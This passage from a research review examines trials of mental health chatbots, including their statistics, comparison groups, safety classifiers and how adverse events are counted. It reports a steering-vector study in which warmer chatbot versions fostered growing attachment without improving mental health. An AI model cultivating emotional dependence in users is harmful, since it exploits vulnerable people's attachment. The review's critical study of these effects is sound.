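The longest of these trials followed people for a year and found no effect on mental health. Norell and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open*, and Gallagher (2026) summarizes them in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*. The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby younger than six months. Half got a generative chatbot called Rosie, and the other half joined a club that sent them a children's book every month.

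After 12 months, average anxiety on the GAD-7 was 0.10 points higher with Rosie (95% range: 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher), and average depression on the PHQ-9 was 0.23 points lower (95% range: 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). Rosie also made no clear difference to emergency visits, postpartum checkups, contraception or sleep.

The 2024 pilot study *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* explains that Rosie answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development from a store of health information. It was not designed to provide therapy. A good answer about whether a baby's rash needs a doctor could spare a mother a night of worry, but it would not teach her how to cope with months of low mood. The title of Gallagher's article could therefore easily mislead readers into thinking that generative chatbots in general do nothing for new mothers' mental health.

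The participants were also mostly well. Their median scores at the start were 2 on the GAD-7 and 3 on the PHQ-9, so at least half of them could not have improved by more than 2 points on anxiety or 3 on depression. This left little room to show that a treatment for depression works. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot that reported results for 28 mothers, had the same problem. Average depression scores were below 4 in both groups at the start, and the changes over three months did not clearly differ between them.

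Book club members received a present in the mail every month and could talk to the study's staff, which Norell and colleagues think may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The Rosie group was paid 50 cents for each question, up to $45. Nearly everyone in it asked at least one question, but because they were paid to ask, this is little evidence of how many mothers would use Rosie unpaid.

Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months than the comparison group (95% range 2% to 92%). This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers examined many outcomes and it did not appear when they analyzed all the follow-ups together. A chatbot that discusses warning signs may also make women more likely to notice and report complications. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using medical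 records, which do not depend on what a participant remembers or recognizes.

### Kai against group therapy

Fewer trials have compared a chatbot with human therapists. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Israel that randomized 977 distressed university students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, 12 weekly sessions of face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. Kai combines exercises from CBT and several other therapies with open conversation. Its software flags messages that suggest acute distress, and licensed clinicians review them and can step in.

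Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* summarizes an April 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, also led by Shoshani, which reports very similar results for 995 students. Both papers describe the same chatbot, comparison groups, length and follow-up, so they probably cover the same trial or largely the same students. Because of this likely overlap, the second paper can't be counted as a replication of the first.

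| Average score | Start | 12 weeks | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7), group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7), waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Kai beat group therapy on anxiety by 2.10 points at 12 weeks (95% range 1.60 to 2.59), an effect size of roughly 0.4. Less than half of that difference came from Kai's users, whose scores fell by 0.91 points. The rest came from the students in group therapy, whose anxiety rose by 1.18 points, almost exactly as much as among those on the waiting list.

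It is unclear why the other students became more anxious. Exams or events in the country could have affected all three groups, in which case Kai protected its users from most of the strain. Of the 110 students on the waiting list who started with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, only eight had dropped below 10 by week 12, compared with 52 of 92 in the Kai group. Usually, more people than that improve while waiting, as people on Therabot's waiting list did.

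The students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 therapy sessions, 91% found the sessions helpful, and 88% reported learning new ways to cope. Yet their own questionnaire answers showed no effect on their anxiety. Satisfaction ratings, which developers often cite as evidence that a chatbot works, were therefore a poor guide to whether the therapy in this trial reduced anxiety.

Group therapy reduced depression scores by 1.25 points more than the waiting list did. Kai reduced them by 0.65 points more than group therapy, with a 95% range from 0.01 to 1.30, but this difference did not meet the stricter standard the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes. Kai also did better on well-being and life satisfaction. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell slightly in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

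Shoshani and colleagues think Kai's advantage on anxiety may have come from its constant availability, since the therapy groups met only once a week. A student who felt anxious the night before an exam could do a breathing exercise with Kai immediately instead of waiting for her next group session. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Researchers could do so by giving some students Kai at all hours and others the same program only during a weekly appointment.

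The researchers estimate that users spent 82 minutes a week with Kai, about as long as a typical group therapy session. That estimate matches the number of words users typed divided by twenty, so it is better treated as a measure of how much they wrote than of how long they spent. Users who used Kai more also improved more. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot also used it more.

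In the Rosie trial, heavier users had worse anxiety at the end, by 1.63 points. The trials randomized who got each chatbot, but users chose how much to use it, so these associations don't show that talking to Kai reduces anxiety or that talking to Rosie increases it. Anxious mothers may have more questions, and students who feel better may be more willing to keep up with a program.

Students with few or weak social ties seemed to gain most from Kai. Compared with the waiting list, it lowered anxiety by 2.92 points among lonelier students and 1.14 among less lonely ones. This is better evidence than the link with heavy use, because loneliness preceded the trial and students were randomly assigned to Kai. The result fits the idea that a chatbot helps partly by keeping people company, but the researchers examined four pre-trial traits and several outcomes, so another trial should check it.

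### Why a win over group therapy does not put chatbots level with therapists

The students' average scores were in the mild range, and the researchers excluded anyone who had a severe psychiatric disorder or was already in therapy, which would rule out many of the people therapists treat. A chatbot that helps mildly distressed students may do nothing for people with long-term severe depression. Therapists may be able to help such people more than they could help the students, who had little room to improve.

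Group therapy is also only one kind of human therapy. The sessions followed a shared agenda, so the therapist could not spend an hour on one student's panic attacks. Individual CBT for an anxiety disorder gives one patient that time, often to help them face the feared situation step by step. The result does not show how Kai would compare with individual treatment, or even with another therapy group run by different people.

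A comparison with an established treatment is informative only if that treatment worked in the trial. If a new antibiotic outperforms an old one in patients whose infections resist the old one, that does not show that the new drug is better in patients for whom the old one works. The Kai trial had the same problem, which was visible because the trial included a waiting list. Without it, readers would have known that the chatbot did better than trained therapists on anxiety, but not that the therapy did no better than no treatment.

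This matters for Woebot, which has also been compared with a human-led group. The review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* cites a randomized trial that found four weeks of Woebot non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group in reducing depression. The review gives no effect size and mentions no significance test for the trial, so readers can't tell how much worse Woebot might have been or whether the CBT group itself reduced depression. If it did not, matching the group would not show that Woebot works.

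By contrast, in a 2025 trial in Ukraine, anxiety fell further in women who saw human therapists than in those who used the chatbot Friend, though it fell in both groups. The women had anxiety disorders and were in much greater difficulty than most students. Those with therapists saw them three times a week, which is far more intensive than a weekly group. Either difference could explain why human therapists did better there than in Israel, but there are too few trials to tell which matters more.

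Therapists also do things that a symptom score does not capture. They may recognize that a patient's low mood is a side effect of medication, notice that she has stopped eating, or arrange an urgent admission. Even in the Kai trial, licensed clinicians were responsible for responding to acute distress, so the students had a chatbot backed by professionals. The Kai researchers wrote, as quoted in Psychiatric News, that such a chatbot is probably best suited to be "an adjunct or early intervention tool".

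No chatbot has been tested thoroughly enough to support a claim that chatbots are equivalent to therapists. Researchers would have to compare a chatbot with a therapy already known to work for the patients in question, include an untreated group or other evidence that the therapy worked in that trial, and set the non-inferiority margin beforehand. They would then have to repeat the comparison with other disorders, more severe illness and different therapists.

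### Ordinary online content and the digital placebo

The Limbic trial raised the possibility that people can get most of the measurable benefit of a digital program without using it much. Researchers call the improvement a digital placebo effect when it comes from the attention and expectations that accompany a credible program rather than from its content.

In *Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control*, Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr (2026) wanted a comparator that resembled what people with low mood or anxiety already do online, which is to look for videos, articles and posts that might help. They randomized 916 adults with raised symptoms of depression or anxiety to three activities, each lasting 10 to 20 minutes. One group completed a program that psychologists had designed to get people doing rewarding things again. Another searched the web for anything helpful. The rest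 browsed a library of 120 popular items, including 48 videos, 22 articles and 13 infographics. Students and members of online support communities had suggested half of the items.

Eight weeks later, distress had fallen by an effect size of 0.40 across all groups. The differences between groups were all below 0.15, and none was statistically significant. The researchers had originally expected the popular content to work best. In a second study, with 431 lonely adults, they compared a purpose-built program for loneliness, a library of popular content and a similar-looking program that only encouraged people to share their feelings with someone close. Loneliness fell by an effect size of 0.53 overall, and the differences between groups were again small, all below 0.12.

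The ingredients that psychologists had put into the purpose-built programs therefore added little or no benefit that the studies could measure. All the activities may have helped for the same reasons, such as getting people to spend a quarter of an hour on the problem and choose something to do about it. Popular content may also contain rougher versions of the same ingredients. A cheerful video urging depressed viewers to go for a walk, for example, gives much the same advice as a clinical program that schedules rewarding activities. Or perhaps none of the activities helped, and people's distress would have eased anyway. Every group in both studies was given something to do, so the results cannot separate a placebo effect from ordinary recovery.

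Expectations alone do not explain the results very well. In the first study, participants found the library about as credible as the psychologists' program. Torous and his co-authors cite that similarity and the small differences in outcomes to argue for comparators that control for credibility and expectation. But in the second study, people rated the purpose-built program as more credible and more likely to help than either alternative, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness fell no further. If expectations explained most of the results, that group should have had at least a small advantage, though the study was too small to rule one out.

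Lower dropout is a practical reason for professional design. In the first study, about 5% of people abandoned the psychologists' program, compared with 10% for the library and 26% for the open web search. As with Limbic Care, the designed product's advantage over the alternative was greater in retention than in how much better people felt.

These findings do not transfer directly to chatbots. A single 20-minute session is a small dose, and people have more opportunity to learn from a program they use every day for weeks. Kaveladze and colleagues also had too few participants, about 300 per group in the first study and 140 in the second, to detect an effect size of 0.2 reliably, so they could have missed differences that would matter across millions of users.

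They do, however, change how to read a trial in which a chatbot beats an e-book. The Woebot and Tess groups received regular messages that seemed to show an interest in them, while the comparison groups received only a link. To test whether the CBT helped, researchers would need a second chatbot with the same name, look and message schedule but no therapeutic technique. It might ask about the user's day and respond kindly.

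Such a chatbot is harder to design than a dummy pill, because kindness and a chance to talk may themselves be treatment. Carl Rogers, whose person-centered therapy shaped much of modern counseling, thought patients got better because of the therapist's empathy and acceptance. Limbic Care's open chat feature follows the principles of his therapy. If a chatbot that only listens worked as well as one that teaches CBT, one researcher would conclude that CBT chatbots are placebos and another that listening works. If listening does work, a new base model could keep every CBT exercise and still help less because it listens less well.

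Kaveladze and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and note that people's online habits when distressed have since changed. Many now turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead of searching for videos. If the comparison group in a trial can seek help as usual, researchers will increasingly be comparing one chatbot with another, even if they did not plan to.

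## Trials of one chatbot against another

If both groups in a trial get a chatbot, both have something to talk to, an app on their phones and a reason to expect improvement. Any difference in the groups' outcomes must then come from differences between the chatbots or from chance. Researchers can compare scripted with generated replies to see what the language model adds, or give therapeutic instructions to only one of two otherwise identical chatbots to see what the instructions add.

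Testing a model update requires the same design. To learn whether a new base model helps people as much as the old one, a seller would randomly assign users to the two versions and compare their symptoms. Three published trials show how much such a comparison can reveal, although none of them tested an update.

### Woebot with and without a language model

In October 2023, Woebot's makers recruited 160 American adults and gave 81 of them a generative version of the chatbot and 79 a scripted version. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. For two weeks, both versions asked users how they felt and why, then guided those with a problem through an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and those in a good mood through a gratitude journal. The generative version composed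 most of its replies with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

The company first used a classifier to check each message to that model for signs that the user intended to harm someone. If it found any, the software withheld the message from the model and offered a list of helplines. A second classifier rejected off-topic messages, including attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. Those instructions prohibited diagnosis, medical advice and offensive language, even when quoting the user. Microsoft, which hosted the model, also ran a content filter. Finally, the software checked each reply for banned words before showing it to the user.

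The first classifier flagged at least one message from 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the scripted group. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many worrying messages it missed. After the trial, the study team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules, though they disliked four. Three were Spanish replies to a user who had typed in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The rules did not prohibit positive remarks about heavy drinking.

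Finding no violations in 2,207 replies suggests a true rate below about 1 in 700, if the replies are independent. At that upper limit, an app sending 100,000 replies a day would still produce more than 100 violations a day.

Users liked the two versions about equally. Satisfaction averaged 23.5 with the generative version and 24.0 with the scripted one, on a scale from 8 to 32. Users' bond with the chatbot, one part of the therapeutic alliance, averaged 3.9 out of 5 in both groups at the end.

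The generative version did understand users better than the scripted one, but this did not produce a visibly stronger bond. When Woebot restated a problem and asked whether it had understood, users of the generative version confirmed 98% of its attempts, compared with 69% for the scripted version. They also exchanged fewer messages with it, an average of 267 compared with 342. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version was more efficient, which is plausible if it needed fewer attempts to understand a problem. But its users may also have had less to say to it.

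For anyone planning to test an update, the most useful result may be participants' guesses about which version they had. The company did not tell them, and at the end 66% of the generative group guessed correctly, compared with 34% of the scripted group. If participants had to choose between the two versions, about 66% of each group guessed generative, as expected if they could not tell the versions apart. Two base models behind the same interface should usually be harder to tell apart than a script and a model, so blinding a test of an update looks feasible.

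The trial could not show whether generated replies reduce depression or anxiety more than scripted ones, because the researchers did not measure symptoms or require participants to have any. Participants also had only two weeks with a single CBT exercise. Even the difference in satisfaction is uncertain. A rough calculation gives a 95% range from 2.5 points worse with the generative version to 1.5 points better. Reviewers have since compared the pooled results of scripted and generative chatbots, but participants in those comparisons were not randomly assigned to one kind or the other.

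### The same model with different instructions

A system prompt is one of the easiest parts of a chatbot to change. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, tested the effect of one with 60 Afghan women, all university students or graduates who were proficient in English. In January 2024, 20 women chatted for an hour with GPT-4, 20 did the same with GPT-4 under instructions to be a supportive listener, and 20 were on a waitlist. The instructions were to be empathetic and nonjudgmental, use simple language, and avoid asking intrusive questions or prompting memories of trauma.

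The women completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale before the chat and a week after it. The scale runs from 0 to 42, and higher scores mean worse symptoms.

| Group (20 women each) | Before | A week later | Average change (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with supportive instructions | 19.65 | 17.05 | Fell 2.60 (0.14 to 5.06) |
| GPT-4 without instructions | 17.35 | 20.50 | Rose 3.15 (0.69 to 5.61) |
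| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | Rose 1.65 (from a fall of 0.81 to a rise of 4.11) |

The changes in the two chatbot groups differed by 5.75 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. Both groups used the same base model and interface, so their different instructions are the most likely cause. If a paragraph of instructions can make this much difference, a seller who rewrites the system prompt after a trial may change the product's effect, even without changing the base model.

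In sample replies to women who said they felt depressed, plain GPT-4 expressed sympathy, said it could not give the help they needed and told them to talk to a professional or someone they trusted. The supportive listener also recommended a professional, but it first reassured them and then offered to keep them company and go on talking. Women rated the supportive listener's emotional responses higher, at 12.0 against 7.4, but rated the two chatbots almost the same on understanding feelings. Much of the instructions' effect may therefore have come from stopping GPT-4 from turning people away. The same instructions might have much less effect on a newer model that responds warmly by default.

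In the pilot, scores rose significantly in the plain GPT-4 group but not in the waiting-list group. This does not show that GPT-4 harmed anyone, because the two groups ended with almost the same scores, 20.50 and 20.20. By a rough calculation, the difference between their changes could be anywhere from 2 points in GPT-4's favor to 5 points against it.

Twenty people per group is also too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. Before the chats began, the average scores of the two chatbot groups already differed by 2.30 points by chance, nearly as much as the supportive group later improved. That group started with the highest average and the plain GPT-4 group with the lowest, so their scores would probably have moved closer together anyway. Comparing only the final scores cuts the supportive group's advantage from 5.75 points to 3.45, with a rough 95% range from 0.2 to 6.7, so the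 instructions could have made a trivial difference or a very large one.

A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size is about 0.9, three times that of antidepressants. Smaller effects reach statistical significance only when chance exaggerates them, so significant results from small trials tend to shrink when the trial is repeated with more people. Sahab and colleagues call their trial a pilot and recommend larger studies. *Assessing the Impact of AI Conversational Agents on the Mental Health* (Wang, Sahab and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment by the same team, which also compared GPT-4 chatbots with different instructions. However, 40 of its 60 participants had also been in the pilot, so it is not an independent check.

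The researchers also found that women improved more when the chatbot's language style was closer to their own, but this analysis combined the two chatbot groups. The supportive listener matched its users' style better and its users improved more, so the correlation could appear even if matching style helped nobody.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared two complete products, ChatMind and ChatGPT. ChatMind is a generative app based on solution-focused brief therapy, in which the therapist helps a client define a goal and find a small step toward it. The trial randomized 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, 44 were assigned nine sessions with ChatMind, 60 were assigned nine conversations with ChatGPT, and 43 only filled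 in questionnaires. The last group was in effect a waiting list, because everyone was promised ChatMind afterwards.

The table gives each chatbot's advantage in points, with 95% ranges. A negative number means that the first-named group did worse.

| Outcome | ChatMind over no chatbot | ChatGPT over no chatbot | ChatMind over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 (0.60 to 4.74) | 2.47 (0.34 to 4.61) | 0.19 (−2.20 to 2.59) |
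| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 1.98 (−0.43 to 4.39) | 1.41 (−0.85 to 3.68) | 0.57 (−1.70 to 2.83) |
| Severity and impairment from depression (ODSIS, 0 to 20) | 1.13 (−0.68 to 2.94) | 0.54 (−1.17 to 2.25) | 0.59 (−1.12 to 2.29) |
| Well-being (WHO-5, 0 to 25) | 0.64 (−1.35 to 2.64) | 1.02 (−0.86 to 2.90) | −0.38 (−2.26 to 1.50) |

People given either chatbot did better on the PHQ-9 than people given none, by enough to matter to a health service, but neither chatbot had a clear advantage on any other measure, including the second depression questionnaire. The evidence for the PHQ-9 result is also weaker than it looks. ChatMind's advantage had a *p*-value of 0.046 after correction for eight tests, but the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only evidence in the direction they predicted. With ordinary two-sided tests, the corrected figure would be about 0.09, above the conventional threshold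 of 0.05. The researchers did not correct ChatGPT's result for multiple tests.

The paper's dropout figures are inconsistent, but even by the lower ones, 37% of participants did not complete the final questionnaire. Only 39% of the ChatMind group started all nine sessions, according to the app's records, while 62% of the ChatGPT group reported completing all nine conversations. ChatMind users had to enter a promotional code first, and Kuta and colleagues suspect that this step and the fixed session format discouraged some people. Among participants who followed the plan, depression fell slightly more with ChatGPT.

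Kuta worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app, so the finding that it did no better than a free rival is not one her employer would have wanted.

Two things complicated the comparison between a therapy chatbot and a general chatbot. The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were an AI therapist, about whatever was bothering them, which may have made it more like ChatMind than it is in ordinary use. The model behind ChatGPT could also change partway through a conversation, because free accounts started on GPT-4o and switched to the smaller GPT-4o-mini when users reached their message limit.

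### Why finding no difference does not prove equality

The difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT on the PHQ-9 was 0.19 points, close to nothing, but the 95% range runs from ChatGPT being 2.59 points worse to its being 2.20 points better. The first would cancel nearly all of ChatMind's 2.67-point benefit, and the second would almost double it. If ChatGPT had been an update to ChatMind, the seller could have truthfully announced that a randomized trial found no significant difference between the versions, even though the update might have removed most of the benefit.

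In this trial, the ChatGPT group also did better than a third group that had no chatbot, by 0.34 points at the bottom of the range. This provides some reassurance that ChatGPT had a benefit of its own, as it probably did. A seller testing an update on existing customers would usually have no group without a chatbot.

In a non-inferiority trial, the seller would have had to decide beforehand how much loss was acceptable. If the new version had to keep at least half of the old one's benefit, the margin would be about 1.3 points. The range extends to 2.59, so the update would fail, even though the average difference was tiny. To pass with the same average difference, the trial would need a range less than half as wide, which would require more than four times as many participants.

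Limbic Care's comparison with a workbook also found no significant difference in depression, but the range of plausible differences was much narrower, which is reasonable evidence that the chatbot and the workbook had similar effects. Readers who see only "no significant difference" in both abstracts cannot tell that only the Limbic Care trial ruled out a large difference.

Poor adherence makes this problem worse. If most people in both groups barely use their chatbots, the groups will have similar scores however much the chatbots differ. This hurts a seller trying to prove that its chatbot is superior, which gives the seller a reason to keep people engaged, but it helps a seller trying to show that an update did no harm. Kuta and colleagues were trying to show that ChatMind was better, but 39% of its users started every session, so the trial might have missed an advantage that regular users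 would have had.

### Specialized or general-purpose?

Researchers disagree about whether people seeking support should use a chatbot built for mental health. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, writing in MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), compares using a general-purpose model as a therapist to performing surgery with a Swiss Army knife. Spichak (2026), in *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?*, reports that Jacobson, who developed Therabot, thinks general models can cause direct harm. He worries, for example, that they give people with obsessive-compulsive disorder the constant reassurance that keeps the disorder going. Torous told Spichak that public models are quickly becoming safer, so companies selling specialized models will have to test their products against them "to do a better job of justifying themselves".

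In the title of their *JAMA* article, *Specialized or General-Purpose—The Wrong Question for Mental Health AI Safety*, Nelson, Kalinich and Torous (2026) reject the choice between specialized and general-purpose chatbots. Their editorial points to one reason, which is that important protections often differ between the base model, the finished product and the API through which developers use the model. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to which protections a user gets.

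The trials support this view in one respect, because every generative chatbot described in them as a mental health product used a general-purpose model. Woebot's makers added classifiers and exercises to an OpenAI model, Sahab and colleagues added a paragraph of instructions to GPT-4, and ChatMind, according to Spichak, was also built on OpenAI's models. Evidence that one of these additions works would not apply to the others just because all three products could be called specialized.

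Data from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot, also show why the layers matter. MindSite News describes an audit of 20,000 real conversations in which another language model flagged 800 as high risk for suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and judged 80 to be high risk. Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of those 80, so the classifier and the chatbot's own responses together missed three. This is encouraging, although the audit excludes any dangerous conversations that the flagging model missed, and it does not show how a general-purpose chatbot would have answered the same people.

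Whether one chatbot works better than another is harder to dismiss as the wrong question when the outcome is symptom reduction. A buyer could reasonably ask whether the years of work on Therabot produced better results than ChatGPT, but none of the three trials shows whether they did. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a Stanford psychologist, similarly told Spichak that the published comparison with ChatGPT did not test "a specially designed foundation model".

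A useful trial would have to specify both chatbots, including any instructions they were given. If the Afghan results hold up, GPT-4 would have been easy for Therabot to beat without instructions and much harder to beat with one supportive paragraph. A company could therefore get the result it wanted through its choice of general-purpose comparator, just as it could by choosing an e-book over a workbook.

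Jacobson told Spichak that his team has internal data showing Therabot to be superior, but the data are unpublished, so nobody outside the team can check them. He said the team will not run a trial against public models because their use can be "profoundly unsafe". This is a serious concern for patients in danger, and the lack of reported safety incidents in Kuta's trial does not rule it out, since only 60 people used ChatGPT and none was in psychiatric treatment. But many people already use AI tools for mental health support. In an October 2025 survey of more than 1,800 American adults that Spichak cites, 35% did so more than once a week. Researchers could recruit people who already rely on ChatGPT, offer Therabot to a randomly chosen half and let the others carry on as before. This would not expose anyone to a public model they were not already using.

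## What the trials measured and what they could not detect

Researchers who gave Therabot to half of a group of ChatGPT users would still have to decide what counts as success. Researchers have measured symptoms, well-being, satisfaction, time spent in the app and visits to the emergency room, and a chatbot can do well on one of these without improving the others. Harm is harder to measure than benefit. Many research teams have not looked for it systematically, and the worst harms are too rare to detect reliably among a few hundred people.

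### What each endpoint can miss

| Endpoint | Example | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, rated by the user | Therabot's users improved by 3.71 points more on the PHQ-9 than the waiting list | People who know they got the chatbot may answer more hopefully |
| Diagnosis, made in an interview | Interviewers checked the accuracy of the GAD-7 this way, but chatbot trials have mostly reported scores | Someone just above the threshold can lose the diagnosis after a tiny improvement |
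| Functioning at work and home | Women with the app in Mexico missed less work | Attendance also depends on the job, the employer and the family |
| Engagement | People opened Limbic Care more than twice as often as the workbook | They may not feel any better for it |
| Therapeutic alliance | Users of both Woebot versions rated their bond with it 3.9 out of 5 | People can feel understood and stay depressed |
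| Use of other care | Women with the app in Mexico were more likely to seek psychotherapy | They may have become more willing to get help, or more in need of it |

Most of the trials relied on self-report questionnaires, and a high score is not a diagnosis. The accuracy figures Spitzer and colleagues published for the GAD-7 imply that if 100 people in a group of 1,000 had generalized anxiety disorder, 89 of them would score 10 or more, but so would 162 of the other 900. Nearly two-thirds of the high scorers would not have the disorder. That proportion is probably lower among people who answer an advertisement for anxiety treatment. Still, researchers who select participants by questionnaire alone don't know how many of them have the disorder, or how many have recovered from it by the end of the trial.

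Having a blinded interviewer diagnose participants at both points would only partly help, because participants would still know whether they had the chatbot. Records of sick days or hospital admissions depend less on participants' hopes, but they change for many reasons besides mental health.

The first Woebot trial lasted two weeks, and the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so students' final answers described their first days with the program as well as their last. A student who began to feel better only in the second week would have looked less improved than she was. Two weeks is also too short to learn whether an improvement lasts. Only the trials of Kai, Rosie and the Mexican app followed people for about six months or more.

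Dropout can hide harm as well as exaggerate benefit. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports a trial of a self-help app in which 9% of app users and 10% of controls had clearly worse depression scores at follow-up. Those figures cover only 211 of the 523 people in the app group, compared with 307 of the 522 controls. If one in five of the missing app users and one in ten of the missing controls had deteriorated, the true figures would have been about 16% and 10%. Nobody knows whether that happened, since people abandon apps that bore them as well as apps that upset them.

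### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

A chatbot company's usage log would look much the same for three people in different situations who each message the chatbot every night at two. One might be doing exercises that are helping him get better, another might be in a crisis with nobody else awake to talk to, and a third might have stopped enjoying the conversations but find it hard to give them up.

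Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, separated some of these possibilities by changing the chatbot while keeping the schedule of use the same. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal calculations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it wrote, which made it joke, claim feelings and express interest in the user, or subtracted the pattern, which made it formal and cold. They randomized 2,028 British adults to versions of different warmth, for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

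In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The researchers also asked weekly about sadness when the conversations ended, which grew over the month and grew faster with the friendlier versions. People who had used those versions also expressed more interest in having an AI companion in the future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as liking something less while wanting it more, a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. They found it in 23% of participants and estimate that the friendlier versions produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed.

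That estimate deserves caution because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some regret at the end of a daily routine is normal. The mental health result is more certain. The friendlier and colder versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% range −0.05 to 0.05) on a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being. The participants came from the general population and were not using a therapy chatbot, so the finding may not apply to depressed patients.

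It does suggest how a seller could misjudge a model update. The friendlier versions scored about 10 points higher for making people feel understood, and they differed from the others only in that adjustment. A seller who tested a new base model by asking users how well it understood them might choose a warmer one and report an improvement, even though users' depression and anxiety had not changed.

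### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI is often taken as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomized 981 people to nine ways of using ChatGPT. Some people typed, some talked to a ChatGPT with a neutral voice, and some talked to one with an engaging voice. Within each of these groups, the researchers assigned some people personal topics, assigned others impersonal topics, and let the rest talk about anything. They measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which roughly means compulsive use with bad consequences.

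Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so this finding is only a correlation, like the link between heavier use and anxiety in the Rosie trial.

An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim, that extended daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes such as decreased socialization", and it spread through the press. Critics objected in a published commentary that people who were already lonely may have turned to the chatbot more often. They also noted that the associations were very small and that participants averaged just over five minutes a day, which seems too little to make anyone much lonelier.

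The critics are right that the trial does not show harm from heavy use, but two of their other arguments are weaker. In one, they imagine a heavy user whose loneliness falls from 32, the highest possible score, to 22. They argue that the analysis would link his heavy use to loneliness because he would still be lonelier than most participants. But Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores. This man would have finished much less lonely than his starting score predicted, so his result would push the analysis toward linking heavy use with less loneliness. The adjustment does not account for someone whose life gets worse during the month, perhaps through a breakup, and who then turns to the chatbot.

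The critics also want the paper to emphasize that participants were less lonely on average after the four weeks. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so this is a before-and-after comparison, like Dartmouth's 51%, and cannot show that ChatGPT reduced loneliness. Their best suggestion is to randomize the amount of use, for example by limiting some people's daily minutes. They also warn against treating a lack of clear evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

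### How researchers count adverse events

In a clinical trial, an adverse event is any "untoward medical occurrence" during the study, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is serious if it leads to death, disability or a hospital stay, or would have done so without intervention. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* explains that for psychological treatments, researchers may also count worsening symptoms, new symptoms and a failure to improve. A failure to improve can be harmful because the patient might have missed a treatment that would have worked.

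About 3 to 10% of psychotherapy patients get worse during treatment. Specialists disagree about whether getting worse is always a side effect, since a patient who begins to face something she fears may feel worse before she feels better.

Many trials of digital treatments don't report adverse events. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported them. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* covered 37 studies of self-help programs for young people, of which 12 described how the researchers had looked for adverse events and 8 reported them as an outcome. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* cites a review of 23 registered trials by Gómez Bergin (2023), in which 26% of the trials reported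 the number of adverse events in their main findings and 17% addressed whether the treatment had caused them.

The 21 studies in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* also included little systematic monitoring of adverse events, although some documented chatbot failures such as missing suicidal thoughts and giving wrong clinical information.

A trial that reports no adverse events may therefore have had none, or its researchers may not have asked about them. Limbic's researchers did ask, and more than a third of each group reported a new health problem. Comparing that figure with the lack of reports from a trial that didn't ask would make Limbic Care look more dangerous just because its researchers were more thorough.

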